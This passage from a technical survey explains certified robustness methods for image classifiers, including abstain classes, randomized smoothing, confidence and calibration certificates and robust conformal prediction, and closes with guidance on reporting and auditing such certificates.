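and refuses to answer when this output is the highest. If A beats it, no other class can overtake A within r. The proof involves no noise and no sample, so the certificate has no failure probability.

The network therefore refuses to answer whenever it cannot certify its prediction to distance r, even if the prediction is probably correct. Let M be the smallest value of (y_A − y_i)/(K_A + K_i), the distance within which A provably keeps the highest class score. The network answers when M > r. By the same bounds, an attacker cannot then make it refuse within a distance of M − r, or make it return another class within M + r. The second distance is larger than M because an input that gets a different answer must also have a certified distance of more than r.

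For example, suppose A scores 5 and B scores 3, with K = 2 for both and r = 0.3. The extra output is 3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2, so the network answers A. M is 0.5, so an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.2 to make the network refuse and at least 0.8 to make it answer B.

Leino and colleagues bound K_i by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. They compute this product once, so certifying an input takes hardly longer than classifying it. The bound is far too large for ordinary networks, so the network has to be trained to keep it small. Training uses the usual loss and treats the extra output as always wrong, which penalises both errors and refusals.

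For any finite set of points that a network can certify with a separate local bound at each point, another network can certify the same points with a single bound for the whole input space. This holds even though the scores change slowly in most places, where a local bound would be tighter. However, training may not find that other network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method certified correct answers for 63% of images at an l2 distance of 1.58.

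### Training an abstain class

One can also train a network to abstain on altered images. Sheikholeslami et al. (2021) did this in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, a year before the sample rejector for smoothing described earlier. They add an abstain class to the network and aim to prove that every perturbed version of an image gets either the true class or "abstain".

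The proof uses interval bound propagation. If an attacker can change each input by at most η, every input lies in an interval of half-width η around its original value. A layer with weights W turns intervals with centres c and half-widths h into intervals with centres Wc (plus the layer's constant term) and half-widths |W|h. Passing these through all the layers gives a range for each final score. The ranges are valid but loose, and they usually get looser with every layer.

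To rule out a wrong class k, the verifier must show that the true class or the abstain class scores higher than k at every point in the ranges. Which of the two does so may vary from point to point, so the verifier looks for a fixed weighted average of their scores that always exceeds the score of k. If the average exceeds the score of k, at least one of the two scores must too.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extends this to several abstain classes. Its first theorem states the condition with the wrong sign, but the proof uses the correct one. The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates in per cent. Verified error is the share of images for which the verifier cannot rule out a wrong class.

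| Method | 8/255: clean error | 8/255: verified error | 16/255: clean error | 16/255: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, no abstain class | 50.51 | 68.44 | 68.97 | 78.12 |
| One abstain class | 55.60 | 63.63 | 66.37 | 67.92 |
| Several abstain classes | 56.72 | 61.45 | 66.25 | 64.57 |
| Several, with a tighter verifier | 56.72 | 57.55 | 66.25 | 62.81 |

At 8/255, one abstain class lowers the verified error by 4.8 points and raises the clean error by 5.1. Adding more abstain classes lowers the verified error by another 2.2 points. The further drop to 57.55% comes from the verifier, and the table has no result for that verifier on the network with one abstain class.

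At 16/255, the networks with several abstain classes have a lower verified error than clean error. This is possible only because abstaining on a clean image counts as an error in the clean error but as a success in the verified error. With the tighter verifier, the networks must abstain on at least 3.4% of all clean images. Therefore, 100% minus the verified error is not the share of images that the network answers correctly and safely.

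Several abstain classes can help because the last layer of a network draws only simple boundaries. Baharlouei and colleagues give an example on a number line, with normal inputs around 0 and attacks around −10 and 10. One abstain class can separate the attacks on only one side from the normal inputs, which leaves an error rate of about 34%. With two, it falls below 10%.

But training may place both abstain classes on the same side, where the second adds nothing. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. On CIFAR-10, a shallow network improved with up to four abstain classes, then got worse, and did worse with ten than with one. They therefore penalize any abstain class that contributes too little to the proofs. This kept performance close to the best for any number of abstain classes from four to ten.

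The uncertain class v in smoothing avoids this problem because a threshold on an uncertainty score can mark off a region of any shape, without retraining. But the distances are not comparable, because on a CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 8/255 per value allows some perturbations with an l2 length of 1.74 and forbids others with a length of only 0.032.

### Certifying the confidence of a smoothed classifier

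In an ordinary smoothing vote, a noisy copy that f assigns to A with 51% confidence counts as much as one it assigns to A with 99% confidence. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) average the confidence values instead of counting votes, then certify a radius within which the average for the predicted class stays above a chosen level.

The simplest certificate uses only the average confidence e. A perturbation of length r cannot lower e below Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − r/σ), by the same argument as for vote shares. The worst case is a network whose confidence is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If the network's actual confidence values are less extreme, their distribution rules this case out.

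The better certificate uses the whole distribution. Choose levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n, and let p_j be the share of noisy copies with confidence of at least s_j. Each p_j is the share of a set of points, so the shift inequality applies to it. Adding up the steps gives

average confidence at x + δ ≥ s₁Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) + Σ (s_j − s_{j−1})Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − r/σ),

where the sum runs from j = 2 to n.

Suppose σ = 0.25, and 80% of the noisy copies have confidence 0.9 in A while the other 20% have 0.3. The average confidence is 0.78, which on its own certifies that the average stays above 0.5 within a radius of 0.193. Using the full distribution of confidences extends the radius to 0.318. In an extreme example from Kumar and colleagues, every noisy copy has confidence 0.55. The average then certifies a radius close to zero, while the exact distribution gives an infinite radius.

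With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the estimated radii for the first example are 0.284 and 0.188. The statistical bound for the distribution has to hold at all levels at once, and it allows an error of about 0.006 in every p_j. The radius for an average above 0.5 therefore cannot exceed about 2.50σ, compared with 3.81σ for counting votes. When the classifier is highly confident on nearly all copies of an input, this method certifies a smaller radius than an ordinary vote.

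These certificates suit a system that rejects an image when its average confidence is below a threshold. The lower bound on confidence gives a distance within which every perturbed version of an accepted image is also accepted, and a corresponding upper bound does the same for rejected images. Ordinary certificates can't replace these bounds, because Kumar and colleagues found that certified radii correlate very little with confidence. Many ImageNet images had a large radius and a low confidence score.

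### Certifying calibration

A classifier is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is therefore a property of many predictions together, and a certified confidence of 0.8 on one input does not imply it. The calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports that tiny perturbations raised this error from 3.7% to 47.2% for an ImageNet network without changing any predicted label.

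Their defence combines two smoothing certificates for each image. One guarantees the label within a radius, and the other gives lower and upper limits on the confidence there. From these limits they compute the worst Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). In the worst case, every right answer has its lowest confidence and every wrong answer has its highest. For a right answer with confidence between 0.70 and 0.95 and a wrong one between 0.50 and 0.80, the worst score is (0.30² + 0.80²)/2 = 0.365.

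The worst calibration error is harder to find, because overconfidence in one prediction can cancel underconfidence in another from the same group, and an attacker can move predictions between groups. Emde and colleagues search for the worst case with an approximate solver. If the solver misses it, the reported error is too small, so the result is an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound like the one on the Brier score.

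On CIFAR-10, the estimated worst calibration error of adversarially trained networks was 10.9% at radius 0.05 and 49.3% at radius 0.5. Fine-tuning on attacks against calibration reduced the error at radius 0.5 to about 41%, but on ImageNet such training improved results by only 1% to 2%. These figures cover only images whose label is certified at the given radius, so an operator would have to account for the other images separately.

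### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction replaces the choice between answering and refusing with a set of possible labels. It uses a score for how well a label fits an image, such as the network's class probability, and a set of labelled calibration images. For 90% coverage, it sets a threshold so that the true label's score reaches it on slightly more than 90% of the calibration images. For a new image, it returns every label whose score reaches the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains its true label with a probability of at least 90%.

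One can turn this into a classifier that may refuse by accepting only sets with a single label. The error rate among accepted answers is then not 10%, as Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, stress for the case of two classes. A set with both labels is never wrong, and an empty set always is, so

error rate among single labels = (overall error rate − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

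If the overall error rate is 5%, no sets are empty, and 40% of inputs get a single label, then 12.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. This calculation assumes that nobody has altered the inputs.

An attack breaks the coverage guarantee because altered images no longer resemble the calibration images. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for perturbations of length up to r. Earlier smoothing-based methods needed around 10,000 noisy copies of each image to bound how far an attack could move each label's score. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced this to about 150 on CIFAR-10 by turning every score into a yes-or-no value.

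In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) add noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, then apply conformal prediction as usual. For a given image and threshold, let b be the probability, over the noise in the new image, that the prediction set contains the true label. For each noisy copy, the set either contains the label or does not, so the shift inequality applies, and the probability after an attack is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − r/σ).

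Nobody knows b for a particular image, only that it averages at least the chosen coverage. The lower bound is a convex function of b, however, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average b. For 90% coverage under attack, it is therefore enough to calibrate for a clean coverage of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, this is 96.3%. Calibrating for a higher coverage lowers the threshold and enlarges the sets.

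Like the guarantee of *RRISE*, this one is an average, taken over images, calibration sets and noise draws. Coverage of 90% could mean that the prediction set always includes the true label for nine images in ten and never for the tenth. R_CC, by contrast, applies to each certified image separately. The noise must be unpredictable, so the system should draw it after the image arrives. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the coverage guarantee.

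In return, the method processes 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes with a diffusion denoiser and a large vision transformer, while the earlier method takes almost six hours with 128 copies per image. The two methods produce sets of similar size, but the faster method's set for a given image varies more from run to run. Zargarbashi and colleagues do not expect their method to beat the earlier one when there is enough computation for many more copies.

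### Guarantees and costs side by side

| Method | What holds under attack | What it needs | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with v | The same class, or no other class, for each certified image | A classifier that handles noise, and a threshold | Typically 100,000 passes |
| Leino and colleagues | No other class, for each answered image, with certainty | Training with the extra output | About one pass |
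| Baharlouei and colleagues | True class or abstention, for each verified image, with certainty | Training with interval bounds | Two passes and a small optimisation |
| Kumar and colleagues | Average confidence above a chosen level, for each certified image | A classifier that handles noise | 100,000 passes |
| Emde and colleagues | A limit on the Brier score of a whole test set | A classifier that handles noise, and labels | 100,000 passes |
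| Zargarbashi and colleagues | True label in the set, on average | A classifier that handles noise, and calibration images | One pass |

Smoothing methods are the practical choice for an existing network that is too large to retrain, with a denoiser in front if necessary. The two deterministic methods suit systems that must respond quickly and whose owners can train the network themselves. Conformal sets are useful when a person or another program can work with a short list of labels.

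### How much abstention can gain

None of these methods establishes how much robustness a classifier could gain from being allowed to refuse. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) partly answers this question. In the paper, a classifier with a reject option is robust on an image at distance r if it classifies the clean image correctly and either classifies correctly or rejects every point within r. Tramèr proves that one can turn any such classifier into one that always answers and is robust at distance r/2 on the same images.

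The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original classifier on the input, and return its answer if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search for a point within r/2 that it does not reject, and return the answer at that point.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most r/2. The clean image lies within the search distance and gets an answer, so the search will find at least one point that gets an answer. Any point it finds is at most r/2 + r/2 = r from the clean image. The original classifier never gives a wrong class within that distance, so the answer must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

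For a neural network, the search in the second step is usually infeasible because it must cover a ball in thousands of dimensions. But the construction needs no further training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. If so, a rejecting classifier that is robust at distance r is about as surprising as an ordinary one that is robust at r/2.

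This lets readers check a large robustness claim by halving the claimed distance and comparing the result with the best classifiers that always answer. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors of adversarial examples, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 had a claimed accuracy of 75% at an l2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier without rejection that has 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them, and later attacks broke several.

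The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at r/2, one can reject every input that has a differently labelled point within r/2, and the result is robust at r. Leino and colleagues do something similar when they refuse near a boundary. This lowers accuracy on clean images, since the new classifier rejects any clean image on which the old one was not robust. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove a related trade-off for two-class problems, where greater robustness means worse performance on unaltered inputs however one chooses the region where the classifier abstains.

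The test is weaker for certified methods, because a slow exhaustive search could well certify more than today's fast methods do. Still, the published figures fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the network with one abstain class had a verified accuracy of about 37% at 8/255, while the best certified classifier without one reached 39% at 4/255. If the 37% includes clean images on which the network abstains, the share that meets Tramèr's stricter definition is lower.

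Däubener and colleagues report a gain of up to 20.93% for R_NCL, which is well within a factor of two. That figure is an average of relative changes, so comparing certified accuracies is a better check. For the model with the 20.93% gain, using entropy as the score, R_NCL certified 25.56% of images at radius 0.8. Under the test, a classifier that always answers would need to certify 25.56% at radius 0.4, and the same model without an uncertain class certified 45.44% there.

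A false claim can pass the test, because the same percentages pass whether they are reported for the majority rule, for which R_NCL holds, or for plurality, for which it does not.

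## Reporting a certificate and checking someone else's

The earlier sections gave the contested input valid radii from 0.185 to 0.335, depending on the voting rule and what the radius has to rule out. A report that gives only one number therefore doesn't specify what an attacker could achieve, and nobody can check it.

### What a report has to state

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Noise level σ and the scale of the inputs | Stretching pixel values from 0–1 to −1–1 doubles every radius |
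| Number of votes n | It limits the largest possible radius |
| Failure probability α and its scope | α may apply to each bound or to the whole certificate |
| Uncertainty score and threshold θ | They determine which copies vote "uncertain" |
| Voting rule | R_NCL holds under the majority rule but not under plurality |
| Which radius | Keeping the same class and avoiding other classes are different guarantees |
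| Treatment of abstentions | It can reverse a comparison between two systems |

A complete certificate for the contested input, with an invented threshold, might read:

> The input is a 32 × 32 colour image with values from 0 to 1. The certificate uses σ = 0.25, 100,000 votes and a total failure probability of 0.001. A noisy copy counts as uncertain if its margin is at most 0.109. The system returns a class only if that class has more than half of all votes. It returns "stop sign" for this image and for any input within an l2 distance of 0.181, and it returns no other class within 0.316.

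Both distances apply to the exact vote shares. A system that draws only 100 votes per prediction may abstain at distances well below 0.181, so the report should also give the number of votes drawn per prediction in operation.

Missing units on a radius are easy to overlook. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses certified radii to measure how little a model's answer reveals about a person's data. If all records within the radius get the same answer, an observer cannot tell from the answer which of them the person submitted. For a classifier of health records with σ = 0.1, 1,000 votes and α = 0.01, the paper reports a median radius of 4.15, although no radius can exceed 2.6σ, or 0.26, with these settings. Probably σ applies to standardised features while the radius is in years of age. A standard deviation of 16 years would account for the difference.

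With 5,000 votes, the ceiling on the radius and the reported median both rise by about 20%, the median to 4.97. The typical record apparently got a unanimous vote both times, so the larger radius comes from extra sampling, not a more stable classifier.

### How to count abstentions

Suppose an operator needs a certified radius of 0.25 and tries three versions of a system on the same 100 test images. The second version has a stricter θ than the first, and the third labels every noisy copy uncertain.

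| | Lenient θ | Strict θ | Always uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and certified to stay so within 0.25 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct, with a smaller radius | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Abstains | 25 | 65 | 100 |
| **Coverage (share of inputs answered)** | 75% | 35% | 0% |
| **Certified accuracy, abstentions as errors** | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| **Certified accuracy, abstentions as successes** | 75% | 95% | 100% |
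| **Certified accuracy, abstentions left out** | 66.7% | 85.7% | undefined |

The lenient version scores better than the strict one if abstentions count as errors, but worse under the other two conventions. If abstentions count as successes, even a system that always abstains gets a perfect score.

Counting abstentions as errors is the safest default, and it is how Cohen and colleagues define certified accuracy. But this figure doesn't distinguish a harmless refusal from a wrong answer, so a report should also give coverage and the error rate among the answers given. In the example, 10 of 75 answers are wrong with the lenient θ and 2 of 35 with the strict one. An operator with enough human reviewers might reasonably prefer the strict version despite its lower certified accuracy.

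Abstentions can count as successes only if the claim is that no wrong answer occurs. Even then, one has to check each abstention, because an attacker may be able to turn it into a wrong answer. Suppose that, with the lenient θ, 20 of the 25 abstentions are certified not to become wrong answers within a radius of 0.25. Suppose also that 12 of the 15 correct answers with a smaller radius might become abstentions but not wrong answers. The share of images protected from a wrong answer is then 50 + 12 + 20 = 82%, which none of the three conventions gives.

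Jin and colleagues report abstentions explicitly because hiding them "would overstate the certified guarantee". The classifier abstains when the votes do not support a certificate at the chosen confidence, so there is no radius to report. At σ = 1.0, it abstained on 8.12% of their health records with 1,000 votes and 3.63% with 5,000.

In one test of attacks that try to reconstruct training images from a model's answers, the model had to answer every query so that an attack could not fail merely because the model refused to respond. This protocol suits a test of attacks, but it cannot provide certified radii for queries that fail certification.

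A report should also separate "uncertain" answers from sampling abstentions, because extra votes can remove only the latter.

### Why an average radius misleads

Many papers score a classifier by its average certified radius over the test images, counting the radius as zero for any image not classified correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach an arbitrarily high average. They also show that which of two classifiers scores higher can depend on the number of votes. In their example, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001, one classifier always predicts the same one of two equally common classes, while the other gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image.

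| Votes per image | Always the same class | 90% of votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and the trivial classifier stays ahead beyond 200 votes. This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, so small gains on easy images can outweigh much larger gains on hard ones.

Sun and colleagues found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that used their own trained models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of these claims relied only on the average radius, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

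They then showed how to deliberately raise the average radius. They started from ordinary noise training, dropped hard images partway through, showed the network easy images more often, and searched for noise that still misled it on those. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius from 0.562 to 0.760, the highest of the methods they compared. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. They acknowledge that the progress at large radii is real, but you can't tell from the average that the network got worse on hard images.

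One recommendation is to fix n and α and report certified accuracy at several radii, using the best σ for each radius. This is fair for comparing training methods, but it can mislead a buyer, because a deployed system usually has a single σ and cannot match the best result at every radius. The buyer needs the full curve of certified accuracy against radius for that σ.

When n differs between studies, they recommend publishing the distribution of the correct class's vote share, estimated from many votes. One model is clearly better than another if, for every share between 0.5 and 1, more of its images reach that share. With an uncertain class, studies should also publish the distribution of the largest wrong class's share, because the protection against wrong answers depends on it. An average would be even less suitable here, because a classifier that is always uncertain would score infinity.

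### Changes and inputs outside the guarantee

An attacker may measure changes in a norm other than l2. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a conversion between norms. For an input with d values, a certified l2 radius R covers every perturbation that changes no single value by more than R/√d. With R = 0.5, this limit is about 2.3 levels out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 image, but only a third of a level on an ImageNet photograph. Changing every value of the photograph by one level gives an l2 distance of 1.5, which is outside the certified radius.

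Moving the whole picture slightly can change it by a much larger l2 distance still. If a 32 × 32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values by the full range, an l2 distance of 9.8, although a person would hardly notice. Rotations have the same effect, so a system exposed to shifts or rotations needs a separate guarantee or at least separate tests.

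The smoothing theorem holds for any input, including one unlike the images the operator used to set the threshold θ, but the reported coverage and accuracy may not apply to such inputs. An earlier section described a threshold that removed a larger share of the noisy copies when the images came from a newer, similar collection. The operator should therefore measure coverage again whenever the cameras, locations or kinds of object change.

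A certified radius does not correct a base classifier that is consistently wrong. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same class 75% of the votes on every input. With σ = 0.25, every input gets a certified radius of at least 0.169, even though the predicted class is the same whatever the image shows. An attacker can also move an input far enough into the wrong class that the altered input gets its own certificate. *Certified but fooled breaking certified defenses with ghost certificates* (2026) studies attacks that aim to produce such inputs.

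### Rounding errors

The smoothing proof uses exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. When a program adds noise to a pixel value, rounding can leave a trace in the last digits that reveals the original value. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built base classifiers that use this trace to tell apart noisy copies of two nearby images, even though the theory assumes that the distributions of those copies overlap heavily.

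One such classifier, for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, received a certified radius of 3 on all 1,000 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test images could add this behaviour to an ordinary network to obtain false certificates on those images.

Their remedy rounds each noisy copy to a fixed grid of pixel levels before classification. It draws these levels directly from probabilities computed with high precision, so adding noise causes no uncontrolled rounding. For f*, the class and the uncertainty score must both come from the rounded copy. Results hardly changed on the ordinary networks they tested. One CIFAR-10 model, for example, certified 60.0% of images at radius 0.5 instead of 60.2%. When all test images shared the same noise, certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82. With fresh noise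 for each image, it took 31.7 seconds. Sharing noise is acceptable for a fixed test set, but a deployed system should not let an attacker learn the noise before choosing an input.

Rounding can also affect the computed radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside radii computed with ordinary software. They succeeded on up to 23% of images for linear classifiers of handwritten digits and on about 16% for a small neural network with a deterministic certificate. Some of these successes came from rounding in the measured length of the perturbation. When they required that length to be provably within the radius, the rate for linear digit classifiers fell to at most 0.16%.

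They also report success on up to 21% of images against randomized smoothing, but this result is doubtful. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce it, and they point out that the attack tried many candidates and accepted a bare majority of sampled votes, so some successes may have been luck. The attack's own figures fit this explanation. At the same noise level, the success rate fell from 21% with 100 votes to 4.8% with 10,000, and extra votes reduce sampling error but not rounding error.

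Jin and colleagues propose using interval arithmetic to handle rounding error. The program replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, rounds the ends outward at every step, and reports the lower end of the final range as the radius. This reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a general solution, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data.

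### Bad random numbers

A certificate also depends on the noise being Gaussian. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered a widely used random-number generator so that its output was no longer Gaussian. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes. Among the images that kept the same predicted class, the strongest alteration inflated the certified radius by more than half for 28%, and by a factor of 81 in the worst case.

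The factor of 81 is less serious than it sounds, because no radius can exceed 0.80 with these settings, so the true radius of that image was below 0.01. The 28% is more worrying, because an operator would rely on many of those radii.

Standard tests from the US standards agency NIST missed the subtler alterations on the short sequences its guidelines allow, but three of them detected every alteration on sequences of a million bits. A common normality test, run on 5,000 noise values, detected all but one of the alterations it was tried on. Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend testing the Gaussian noise itself, with several tests and about 100,000 values. This testing is too slow to run continuously, so the operator also has to protect the generator from tampering.

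The attacker needs access to the victim's software or hardware. This is a strong assumption, but the US National Security Agency has already placed a backdoor in a random-number generator that commercial encryption software used.

### Does certified robustness make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet improve security and may even reduce it. A certificate cannot show whether someone has already altered an input, since clean and altered inputs can both receive one. Users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions, and the result is "security theater". They also criticise the field for testing on a few standard image datasets, rarely comparing how much computation different kinds of certificate need, and producing little code fit for deployment.

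The 2025 paper argues that a certificate can help an attacker, who can skip the region where no adversarial example exists. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) supports this with an attack that uses certificates to guide its search. The attack found the smallest adversarial perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation length by more than 10%. The 2025 paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

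Defenders of certification can answer part of this criticism well. The attack in the 2024 paper finds shorter adversarial perturbations outside the certified radius, but a valid certificate still rules out any within that radius. Hiding the radius also does little against an attacker who can compute it from a copy of the network.

An operator does not need to know whether an input is clean, because a certificate for the received input also covers any clean original within its radius. Apart from sampling error, certified accuracy on labelled test images is a lower bound on accuracy under attacks up to the chosen distance, which an empirical defence does not provide.

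The 2025 paper accepts the reply that partial protection is better than none, but argues that the way certificates are presented makes misplaced trust likely. That is a claim about how people behave, and the paper reports no measurements of it for certified robustness. Its objection to the threat model is harder to answer, because the replies above all assume an attacker who stays within a small l2 distance, and many real attackers have no reason to do so.

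### A checklist for an auditor

1. Write down which changes an attacker could realistically make, and convert them into l2 distance. If they exceed the certified radii, the certificates do not address the threat.
2. Obtain the raw vote counts for every label, including "uncertain", and recompute some of the radii. Every share must be a fraction of all n copies.
3. Compare each radius with the ceiling σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). A larger value means wrong units or a wrong calculation.
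4. Read the code that makes predictions. It must use the same σ, score, θ and voting rule as the certificate.
5. Measure coverage, errors among the answers, and certified accuracy on labelled images that the supplier has never seen.
6. Repeat some certificates with a trusted random-number generator and with noisy copies rounded to a fixed grid.
7. Attack 100 certified inputs within their radii, and confirm any apparent success with a large number of fresh votes. With α = 0.001, the chance that even one of the 100 certificates is false is at most 10%, so a single confirmed success calls for an investigation.
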